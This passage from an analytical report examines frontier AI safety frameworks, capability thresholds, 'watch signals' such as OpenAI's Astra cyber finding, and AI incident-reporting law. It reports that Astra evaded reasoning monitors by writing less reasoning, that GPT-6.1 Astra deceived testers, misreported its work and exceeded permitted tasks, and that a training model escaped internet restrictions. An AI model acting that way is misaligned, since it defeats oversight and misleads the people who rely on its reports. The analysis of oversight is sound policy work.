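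OpenAI reports in its safety framework that it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had reached it. It gives this precautionary classification as an example of past caution and doesn't promise to do it every time. OpenAI also recognises that on some tests a low score helps to rule out a capability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has it.

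The governance document doesn't replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates to 2023. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a finished version by the start of December. It was still using the old labels in November, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, after rating the previous model High.

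The delay matters because the April 2025 framework defines Critical capabilities but leaves the standard for Critical safeguards to be specified later, so outsiders can't look up which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in September 2026 it placed Astra at that level under the existing version.

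The existing version also has no formal status for a model whose capability level is in doubt, although the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more research. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra, a situation the framework has no term for. The rewrite would be a good opportunity to add such a status.

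### METR's template

A framework can also include a lower tier because the evidence is weak. Under METR's template for developers behind the frontier, a company may treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as the model scores below both a general ability threshold and the Pre-Hazard Thresholds, and the company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The Pre-Hazard Thresholds are scores on tests that are cheap to run, set well below what human experts achieve. One suggested test consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. Experts score 79% on it, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 57.4%. METR leaves the threshold blank for the company to fill in. When a model reaches it, the developer must begin much more demanding tests against the Hazardous Capability Thresholds, even though the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.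 This step is very similar to opening a watch signal.

For the demanding tests, METR asks the developer to publish two kinds of score. The developer is confident that a model scoring below the first, the "early warning threshold", lacks the hazardous capability. The second, the "hazardous capability indicator", is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. If a company set them at 45% and 75%, a score of 40% would rule out the capability, and a score of 80% would be typical of a dangerous model. A score of 60% would be a watch signal, because it is too high to rule out the capability but lower than the company would expect from a model that has it.

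Under the template, a developer that can't rule out a capability in this middle range must apply the safeguards the capability requires, or halt development and deployment until it can. A model at 60% therefore gets the same safeguards as one at 80%.

METR's template also sets time limits. The developer repeats the demanding tests at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is strong enough for the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development. These rules would make it hard for a company to leave an awkward result unresolved indefinitely. But METR offers the template only as an example, and cautions that this part may not be adequate for developers of the most advanced models.

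### Pairing risks with controls

Whatever level a model reaches, someone has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its own advisory group judges what is sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as clearly better than its predecessor, but argues that it isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

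*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) summarises SaferAI's risk management framework, by Campos and colleagues. A developer starts from its risk tolerance, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for the level of risk, and key control indicators, which do the same for how well the safeguards work. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold, and a developer that can't achieve this should pause development or deployment.

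For example, a company might decide that if a model completes six of ten hacking tasks, outside testers must be unable to get past its safeguards in more than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the model completes seven tasks and the testers succeed in 1 attempt in 200, the company has to pause. It can't argue that the safeguards are sufficient, because it has already defined the word. (These figures are invented.)

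SaferAI's scheme has no separate tier for weak evidence. Instead, SaferAI asks developers to build safety margins into the thresholds, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A margin makes the developer act early, but the record doesn't show whether a model that reached the threshold had a proven dangerous ability or was only close to having one. A company could fix this by labeling each indicator with the strength of its evidence.

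### How precise the thresholds are

Stelling and colleagues used the same framework to assess the published policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 54%.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with the best existing practice on every criterion |
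|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Companies can't fix their thresholds just by copying each other, because thresholds belong to the part of the assessment where combining every company's best practices would still give the lowest score. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, in numbers or in words. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

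The two companies' rules on AI research differ in precision. OpenAI's Critical level includes a fivefold speed-up over 2024. Google's first CCL in this field describes a model whose use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If research ran twice as fast as before, it would clearly fall short of OpenAI's figure, but two people at Google could disagree about whether it met the CCL. OpenAI also puts numbers on severe harm, but they don't amount to a risk tolerance because OpenAI doesn't state how likely such a harm would have to be before it refused the risk.

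Campos and Papadatos helped write both the SaferAI framework and the assessment, so the percentages partly measure how closely companies follow the assessors' own approach. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a policy contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. The assessment also doesn't cover Google's TCLs or OpenAI's governance document, which came later. Even so, anyone can check the finding about vague wording by reading the policies, and it holds for parts of the newer texts too.

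Companies may have a legal reason to keep their thresholds vague. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The more exactly a company defines a threshold, the easier it is to prove that the company ignored it. A law that sets minimum standards for the thresholds themselves would weaken this incentive.

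### Fixed and movable thresholds

Critics of vague or movable thresholds worry that a company with a finished model and an unwelcome test result may never have to record a finding if it chose the threshold, ran the test and can also move the threshold. Google can move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, and its framework doesn't define how far below a CCL counts as "distant". If a threshold is vague, a company can avoid a finding without moving it, by accepting that progress has sped up but denying that the change is "substantial".

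The usual objection to fixed scores is that they go out of date quickly. METR's template illustrates the problem. A threshold just below GPT-4o's 57.4% would have been a sensible warning level in 2024, but by now every new model would probably exceed it, and staff at a developer that kept it would learn to ignore the warnings. A fixed score can also become too lenient, because better supporting software can bring more ability out of an unchanged model. A model with a reassuring result last year may therefore need testing again this year.

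A recent proposal for a common numerical measure has some of the same difficulties. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested basing shared thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

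A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower values mean better prediction. Perplexity is attractive because it tracks general progress with one number and has no pass mark that becomes too easy as models improve.

The measure is less suitable as a binding limit for all developers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies split text into pieces differently. If another company's model gave the same passage the same total probability but split the passage into half as many pieces, its perplexity would be 16 instead of 4. Pachocki also acknowledges that the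 measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model far more capable without improving its prediction of text. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because those values come from the company's internal code.

Perplexity also isn't tied to any particular way a model could cause harm. At most, a low value could show that a model is capable enough to need closer examination, much like METR's threshold for general ability. OpenAI seems to intend something similar. To go beyond the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI also wants the limits to evolve and accepts that applying them will take judgement, so even this numerical proposal doesn't settle the dispute in favour of fixed limits.

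Much of the disagreement goes away if a framework holds the harm and the baseline constant and lets only the test scores change. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google compares the harm from misuse with the harm in a world without generative AI. Neither baseline shifts as models improve, and a developer can replace an outdated test without changing the harm it tests for.

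Developers' standards can shift with comparisons to rivals. Google's framework, for example, makes allowance for weaker protections on other public models. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These limits are sensible, but they still let the least careful company influence the standard for the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

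Developers will sometimes have to change the test scores they use as alert thresholds. They should be free to lower a threshold, because that only makes them investigate sooner. Raising one after a model has reached it should require evidence other than the disputed score, such as a harder test that the model fails despite a serious effort to help it pass. The company should also publish the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change. Under METR's template, a committee approves any update at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer then publishes the change and keeps links to earlier versions. Two weeks isn't long, but it would prevent a company from moving a threshold on the same day its model crosses it.

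### Who decides

These rules depend heavily on who applies them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google's framework refers to an "appropriate governance function" without naming it. METR would have an internal committee and an outside organisation jointly make the final decision on which capabilities a developer has ruled out, which is the strongest arrangement of the three.

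Independent checks are rare. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment of twelve companies, the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Even a precise threshold may do little good if the people who want to release a model also decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

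| Framework | Lower tier, and what "lower" means | Upper tier | What moves a model up | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, alert thresholds | Alert threshold: earlier stage | CCL | An assessment that it has reached the CCL | Alert: a response plan. CCL: safeguards and a safety case | An unnamed governance function |
| Google, tracked levels | TCL: lesser severity | CCL | Enough ability to contribute to severe harm | TCL: a residual risk assessment and proportionate safeguards. CCL: as above | An unnamed governance function |
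| OpenAI, thresholds | High: lesser ability | Critical | Test results and overall judgement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, categories | Research: less developed science, or only an indirect risk | Tracked | The field, not the model, moves up by meeting five criteria | Research: better tests and threat models. Tracked: tests for every covered release | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
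| METR's template | Pre-Hazard Threshold: weaker evidence | Hazardous Capability Threshold | Demanding tests that fail to rule out the capability | Pre-hazard: demanding tests. Hazardous: safeguards or a halt | A committee and an outside organisation |
| SaferAI, as Stelling and colleagues summarise it | No lower tier, but a safety margin | Risk indicator threshold | A measured indicator that reaches the threshold | Safeguards that meet the paired control threshold, or a pause | The developer, under independent oversight |

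## What to do while a signal is unresolved

A developer can decide in advance who applies its thresholds and still have no plan for an uncertain test result. OpenAI got such a result for Astra in August 2026. It published updates on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, so outsiders can follow this signal from the first warning to the finding.

### Astra in August 2026

In early August, OpenAI's internal tests showed a large improvement in Astra's hacking and in its ability to write software with little supervision. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it published that conclusion the next day.

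OpenAI began restricting Astra without waiting for more tests. It started moving work on Astra into isolated environments with limited access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption and other protections for its weights. Automated monitors read Astra's written reasoning and alerted security staff to risky activity. OpenAI also paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the stricter rules.

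The signal was still open on 18 August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the attack on Hugging Face and the Astra results as reasons, so the signal explains only part of the pause. Its largest planned training run was on hold, and a "significant number" of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring also added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

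OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced a finding on Astra's capability. It had paused the run because its safeguards were too weak for a model that might be Critical. Once it had put the new security requirements in place, that reason no longer applied, whatever the tests eventually showed.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Each test removed a different doubt, but OpenAI hasn't dated the tests, and some may have begun before 7 August.

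| Evidence | Doubt it removed | Doubt that remained |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect score on a benchmark of 41 known flaws | Whether some of the benchmark's tasks were beyond Astra | Whether Astra had memorised the answers |
| A large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 newer flaws | Whether memory explained the whole improvement | Whether Astra could break well-protected products by itself |
| Expert-led tests on a hardened browser and operating system | Whether Astra needed human ideas to find and exploit unknown flaws | Whether it could do so across many critical systems |

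OpenAI had reason to suspect that Astra was relying on memory. In one benchmark task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and attacked through that one instead. During the test on the 20 newer flaws, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

In the expert-led tests, OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. They could step in for safety and to check the results, but not to suggest ideas. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, and the specialists then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. If they had stopped at the first success, a critic could fairly have objected that the target was too easy.

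The finding is still open to dispute. One way to meet the Critical threshold is to produce working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI describes expert-led success on one browser and one operating system. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in databases, phones and a browser, but its browser test had an important layer of protection switched off, and it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A strict reader could conclude that Astra can break some hardened systems but hasn't been shown to break many. OpenAI's judgement still seems right on balance, because missing a Critical capability would have been far worse than raising a false alarm.

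When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. In one test, Astra knew that a monitor would read only its written reasoning. It then wrote less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught all the attacks. OpenAI relies on monitoring to make a Critical model safe enough to release, so the evasion is a watch signal about a safeguard for a confirmed risk.

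### Three earlier precautionary classifications

Developers had applied stronger safeguards to unproven capabilities at least three times before Astra. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model's weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't determined that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule out the need as it had for earlier models.

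In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks with a web browser and other tools, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI used similar wording in February 2026, when it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Test scores had risen steeply before that decision. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November.

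| Model | Precaution | What happened to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a later finding on this model |
| ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, July 2025 | Still open for OpenAI's models in September 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Later models clearly reached High, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have settled it for this one |
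| GPT-6 Astra | Critical-level precautions in cybersecurity, August 2026 | Confirmed after 25 days |

The biology question has gone unresolved the longest. Fourteen months after the ChatGPT agent decision, OpenAI was still treating Astra as High as a precaution. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy and is considering retiring them. Without them, Astra would exceed the threshold on one of the two remaining tests.

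One of the three passes also depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, on the grounds that the model might have been able to answer. The 90% figure is a sensible upper limit for deciding on safeguards, but it can't confirm that Astra has the capability. OpenAI notes that laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

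In cybersecurity, better models have made it less important to settle whether an earlier one reached the High level. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and by September it had retired two of its tests for that level because models scored too well on them. It still described GPT-5.3-Codex as a model it had "treated as" High. Finding out whether GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level would hardly affect today's safeguards, though it would help OpenAI learn how often its early warnings are right.

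Astra's case probably moved faster for two reasons. Specialists can quickly check a working attack, while the equivalent proof in biology requires a long trial with novices. OpenAI also wanted to release Astra and needed to know which safeguards the release required. ChatGPT agent already had its precautions in place when it went on sale, so OpenAI had less reason to settle the question afterward. Precautions reduce the immediate danger, but they can also remove the pressure to find out whether the danger is real.

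### A release withheld over behaviour

The signal about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned propensity. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

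Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the result. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. OpenAI confirmed unwanted behaviour in tests but didn't establish that it would lead to severe harm in use, so it is a watch signal under the two tiers.

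Withholding a release is easy to reverse, and OpenAI gave up fairly little by doing so here, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers already had a strong model. The decision is only modest evidence of how OpenAI would act under greater pressure, because a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

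The signal remained open after the release plan. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model, so the signal should carry over to them.

### A procedure for open signals

These cases suggest a five-part procedure: name an owner, limit exposure, choose a test, set a deadline, and decide beforehand what happens if the deadline passes without an answer.

The owner should be one senior person with the authority to restrict the model and the budget to test it. That person shouldn't also be responsible for the release date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes structured safety documents, called safety cases, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, the senior leader in charge of a run would answer for its safety case and for the response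 to any incident. This makes responsibility clear, but gives it to someone who wants the run to succeed. The proposal partly corrects for that by having another staff member write a dissenting report on the safety case and by letting each senior reviewer veto the run.

The owner should limit exposure on the first day, using measures the company can undo. In July 2026, OpenAI found new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. If such a pause turns out to be a mistake, the company loses some work. The company should postpone anything it can't undo, above all publishing the model's weights, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

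The measures should also match the threat. If criminals might misuse a skill, the company should limit who can use it. If the model might act without permission, vetting customers does little, so the company should limit what the model can access, even within the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access for this reason.

To choose a test, the owner can write down what the company would do after each possible result and skip any test that couldn't change the decision. OpenAI would have learned almost nothing by repeating the benchmark on which Astra had scored 100%, but poor results on the 20 newer flaws could have weakened the case against the model. In biology, a large practical trial with novices is the test most likely to change the decision.

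The deadline for resolving a signal has to suit the danger. When an alert indicates that a model may be breaking a critical security boundary, OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing unless the alert is disproved is the right default, but it relies on people to act. On 20 September, a model in training got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The 30-minute rule covers only the highest-priority alerts, so the delay didn't necessarily break it.

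Under OpenAI's proposal of 28 September, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. That is safer than relying on someone to pause it manually, especially at night. But a busy engineer could acknowledge an alert without resolving it and let the run continue. The run should therefore pause automatically again if nobody has explained the alert by a later deadline.

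A capability signal may take weeks or months to resolve. The natural deadline is the next step that would increase exposure, such as a release or a larger training run. If the signal is still unresolved by then, the company should apply the safeguards it would use for a confirmed risk. It should still call it a watch signal, because a missed deadline is not evidence about the model.

The developer with the surprising virus-test score could follow the schedule below. The times are invented.

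| When | What the developer does | If there is no answer by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Names an owner and limits detailed virology help to vetted laboratories | Not applicable |
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Tests the model on new, unpublished questions of equal difficulty | Applies full biological safeguards and goes on to the next test |
| Months 2 to 8 | If the score holds, compares novices with and without the model on harmless laboratory work | Keeps full safeguards, asks an outside reviewer to approve any extension, and carries the signal over to the next model |

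If results on the new questions cleared the signal, the developer could restore normal access within a month. If the trial instead showed that novices did much better with the model, the developer would classify the risk as confirmed.

### What developers and evaluators each owe

An evaluator's job is to report what the evidence supports. The developer has to decide how to respond, because it controls the model and knows more about its safeguards. Problems arise when either does the other's job, for instance when a developer softens an evaluator's wording or an evaluator leaves out a worrying result because the product seems safe overall.

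Developers should give evaluators enough time and access to reach a useful answer. AISI had too little of both when it tested Astra. Summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from up to 80% of some long cybersecurity runs, and AISI couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. A developer that restricts testing in this way can't cite the absence of a bad finding as reassurance.

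AISI worded its unresolved finding well. It estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra was also much better at controlling what its written reasoning contained. AISI concluded that these abilities could enable Astra to evade monitoring. It added that it hadn't directly tested whether Astra succeeds, that leaked answers might have inflated the estimate, and that its time was limited.

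SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, was similarly careful in reporting a test of models' ability to evade biosecurity screening. Astra averaged 0.728, barely above Sol's 0.726, but one of its responses was the first SecureBio had seen receive full marks. The average alone would have hidden that response, but reporting only the full marks would have exaggerated its importance. SecureBio reported both, along with its experts' doubts about whether the method would work in practice.

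"Cannot rule out" is weaker than it sounds, because it is true of both a 2% chance and a 90% chance, and readers easily miss the doubt it expresses. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The same day, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined that the model presented a Critical risk. The finding two weeks later happened to match that report. If the tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI would have seemed to withdraw a conclusion it had never reached.

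A better statement would give the observation, its limits and the result that would settle the question. For example, an evaluator might report that a model solved nine of 20 hacking tasks, above the preset threshold of five for further investigation. The report would add that testers had three days and nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show whether the model could attack a defended one. It would also give a probability, or a range, if the evaluator could estimate one, and name the next test and the scores that would confirm or clear the signal.

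### Delay, permanent precaution and ignored alarms

A company may leave a signal open because a finding would mean paying for pauses and extra safeguards that rivals may not adopt. InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In the policy it revised in February 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

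The argument has some force against a long halt to all development by one company. It is much weaker against restricting a single model for a few weeks while specialists test it, because the company's other work can continue. Every developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

The most direct remedy is to require the same safeguards for an open signal as for a confirmed risk. The developer then gains nothing by avoiding a finding. But it also has less reason to pay for the work that would resolve the signal, and precaution may continue for years with no new evidence. The biology case shows that this can happen without bad faith.

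Permanent precautions can hinder legitimate research. In SecureBio's tests, Astra with its safeguards refused 83% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66% for Sol, but it also refused nearly 5% of harmless ones, compared with 1% for Sol. The added protection may be worth the extra refusals. OpenAI reduces the burden on researchers by giving vetted life-science organisations broader access, which helps whether or not the suspected danger is real.

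The developer should have to justify each renewal of its precautions with a new result or a funded plan to get one. If no practical test exists, it should say so publicly. Precautions shouldn't expire automatically, because a dangerous model doesn't become safe on a particular date. Making the next release depend on an answer adds pressure to find one, as it probably did with Astra, provided an outsider checks that the company hasn't just chosen the most convenient answer.

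Frequent alarms create a different problem, since staff who see hundreds of false ones may stop checking. Suppose a company monitors a million sessions a day, of which 10 involve dangerous behaviour. A monitor that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would produce about 10,000 alerts a day, which is too many to investigate, and only about one in a thousand would be genuine.

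A second check can reduce the number of alerts. If it caught 95% of the genuine cases it received and wrongly passed on 0.1% of the false ones, staff would see about 19 alerts a day, roughly half of them genuine. (These figures are invented and assume that the two checks make independent errors.) OpenAI's monitoring works similarly: detectors that are cheap to run pass possible problems to automated investigators that cost more to run, before the system pages anyone. Each stage can lose genuine cases, so the company should regularly examine a sample of the alerts it discarded.

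### Outside review and a public record

Even with good deadlines, developers mostly judge their own cases, as OpenAI did with Astra. An early edition of METR's survey found that all three policies it covered included plans to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Outside testers have since become common, but even those that can publish a worrying result usually can't require the developer to act on it.

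At a minimum, developers could be required to get an outside reviewer's approval before extending a deadline, clearing a signal, or relaxing safeguards while a signal is open. These are the decisions where a favourable answer benefits the developer most. The reviewer would need the full test records and the power to order another test. Confirming a risk needs less outside review, because a company rarely benefits from exaggerating the danger of its own product, though it might do so for publicity.

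Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could set common deadlines and supply reviewers, which would also reduce each company's fear of falling behind if it acts alone. But a body that these companies control would be judging its own members, so it would need reviewers they can't dismiss.

A public record of signals opened, confirmed and cleared would let others see how the system works over time. The entry for Astra's cyber capability might look like this.

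| Field | Public information on Astra |
|---|---|
| Question | Does Astra meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity? |
| Opened | 7 August 2026 |
| Interim measures | Isolation, monitoring, stronger protection of the weights, and a pause in work that didn't meet the new rules |
| Deadline | None in OpenAI's August statements |
| Result that would clear the signal | None in OpenAI's August statements |
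| Outcome | Confirmed on 1 September 2026 |

The two missing items mattered little this time because OpenAI reached an answer within a month. If it hadn't, outsiders would have had no set date for asking why there was no answer.

Suppose a company's records over several years showed that it had opened 30 signals, confirmed six, cleared four and left 20 open for more than a year. Critics could reasonably suspect it of avoiding answers. If it had confirmed 28 of the 30, it would probably be opening signals too late, since an early warning system should produce some false alarms. The records would also show whether signals the company considered 30% likely to be real turned out to be real about 30% of the time, at least among those it resolved.

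Publishing the record has drawbacks. Details of an unfixed software flaw could help attackers, so the company would have to delay publishing some of them. The company might also open fewer signals if journalists treated each one as a scandal. And the record can't include a signal that the company never opened, unless outside evaluators can add entries themselves.

OpenAI publishes a good deal, but mostly when it releases a model. In April 2025, it promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings with each frontier release. The promise does not cover a model that OpenAI shelves, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the behaviour that stopped the release may return in a successor. A duty to publish that begins when a signal opens would cover both released and shelved models.

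## When a signal should be reported

A public record may be too slow when another country or company needs to act within days. Suppose a developer finds that someone has copied the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons. The developer can see the copying in its logs, but not who has the copy or what they are doing with it. If the law requires a report only after somebody has been hurt, the developer does not have to report the copying yet. A hospital that later treats the first patients may not know that an AI model was involved.

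For most kinds of AI incident, the early stages are visible almost only to developers, who have the least incentive to report them. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) call this problem "detection asymmetry" in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. In a shorter account of the research, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado warn that if a rule requires confirmed harm, the report will usually come when the chance to intervene may already have passed.

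### Incidents and hazards

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers. Under the full definition, which beSpacific quotes, an incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's incident monitor also counts near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, as hazards.

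The stolen weights are a hazard until somebody uses them to hurt people, which would be an incident. Hazards and incidents differ in whether harm has occurred, while confirmed risks and watch signals differ in how strong the evidence is. A risk can be confirmed before any incident, as Astra's hacking ability was. The evidence about an incident can also be weak, for instance if a hospital's computers fail and nobody knows whether an AI agent was responsible. A law that covers only incidents therefore misses most watch signals and many confirmed risks.

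### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These are events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the last category can apply without a set amount of harm. It is also hard to apply quickly, because a developer would first have to work out which obligations count and what a breach would look like in its own data.

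The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act requires less certainty about the cause. Developers that sign it should report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days if they suspect with "reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved. On this wording, they don't have to trace what the thief did next. But the Code has no separate channel for near misses. According to Gomez and colleagues, a developer may mention a near miss only when reporting on a serious incident, either in updates, which can be four weeks apart, or in a final report up to 60 days after the incident ends.

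California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
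4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception trigger applies before anyone is harmed, and it excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit that behaviour. For example, when testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors and it did, the result would not have met the trigger.

New York's RAISE Act originally required developers to report certain events that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law largely follows California's definitions, so an event usually has to cause harm before developers must report it, but they have much less time to do so than in California.

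| Rules | Must harm have occurred? | Can evidence of increased risk be enough? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, except for a breach of rights obligations | No | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually, though a serious cybersecurity breach may be enough | Not by itself, but a suspected link to a breach can be | Five days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for three of the four kinds | Yes, if the model deceives its developer | Normally 15 days from discovery |
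| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Usually, as in California | Largely as in California | 72 hours |

None of these triggers would cover a surprisingly good score on a virus test, or would have covered OpenAI's doubts about Astra in August 2026, which the company chose to publish. But California expects large developers to assess catastrophic risk every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule, so a signal might reach the state through those assessments, though perhaps months late.

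Lawmakers can write a broader reporting trigger. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy and health, organisations must report an incident that has caused *or could cause* severe disruption or financial loss.

### Eight criteria for international escalation

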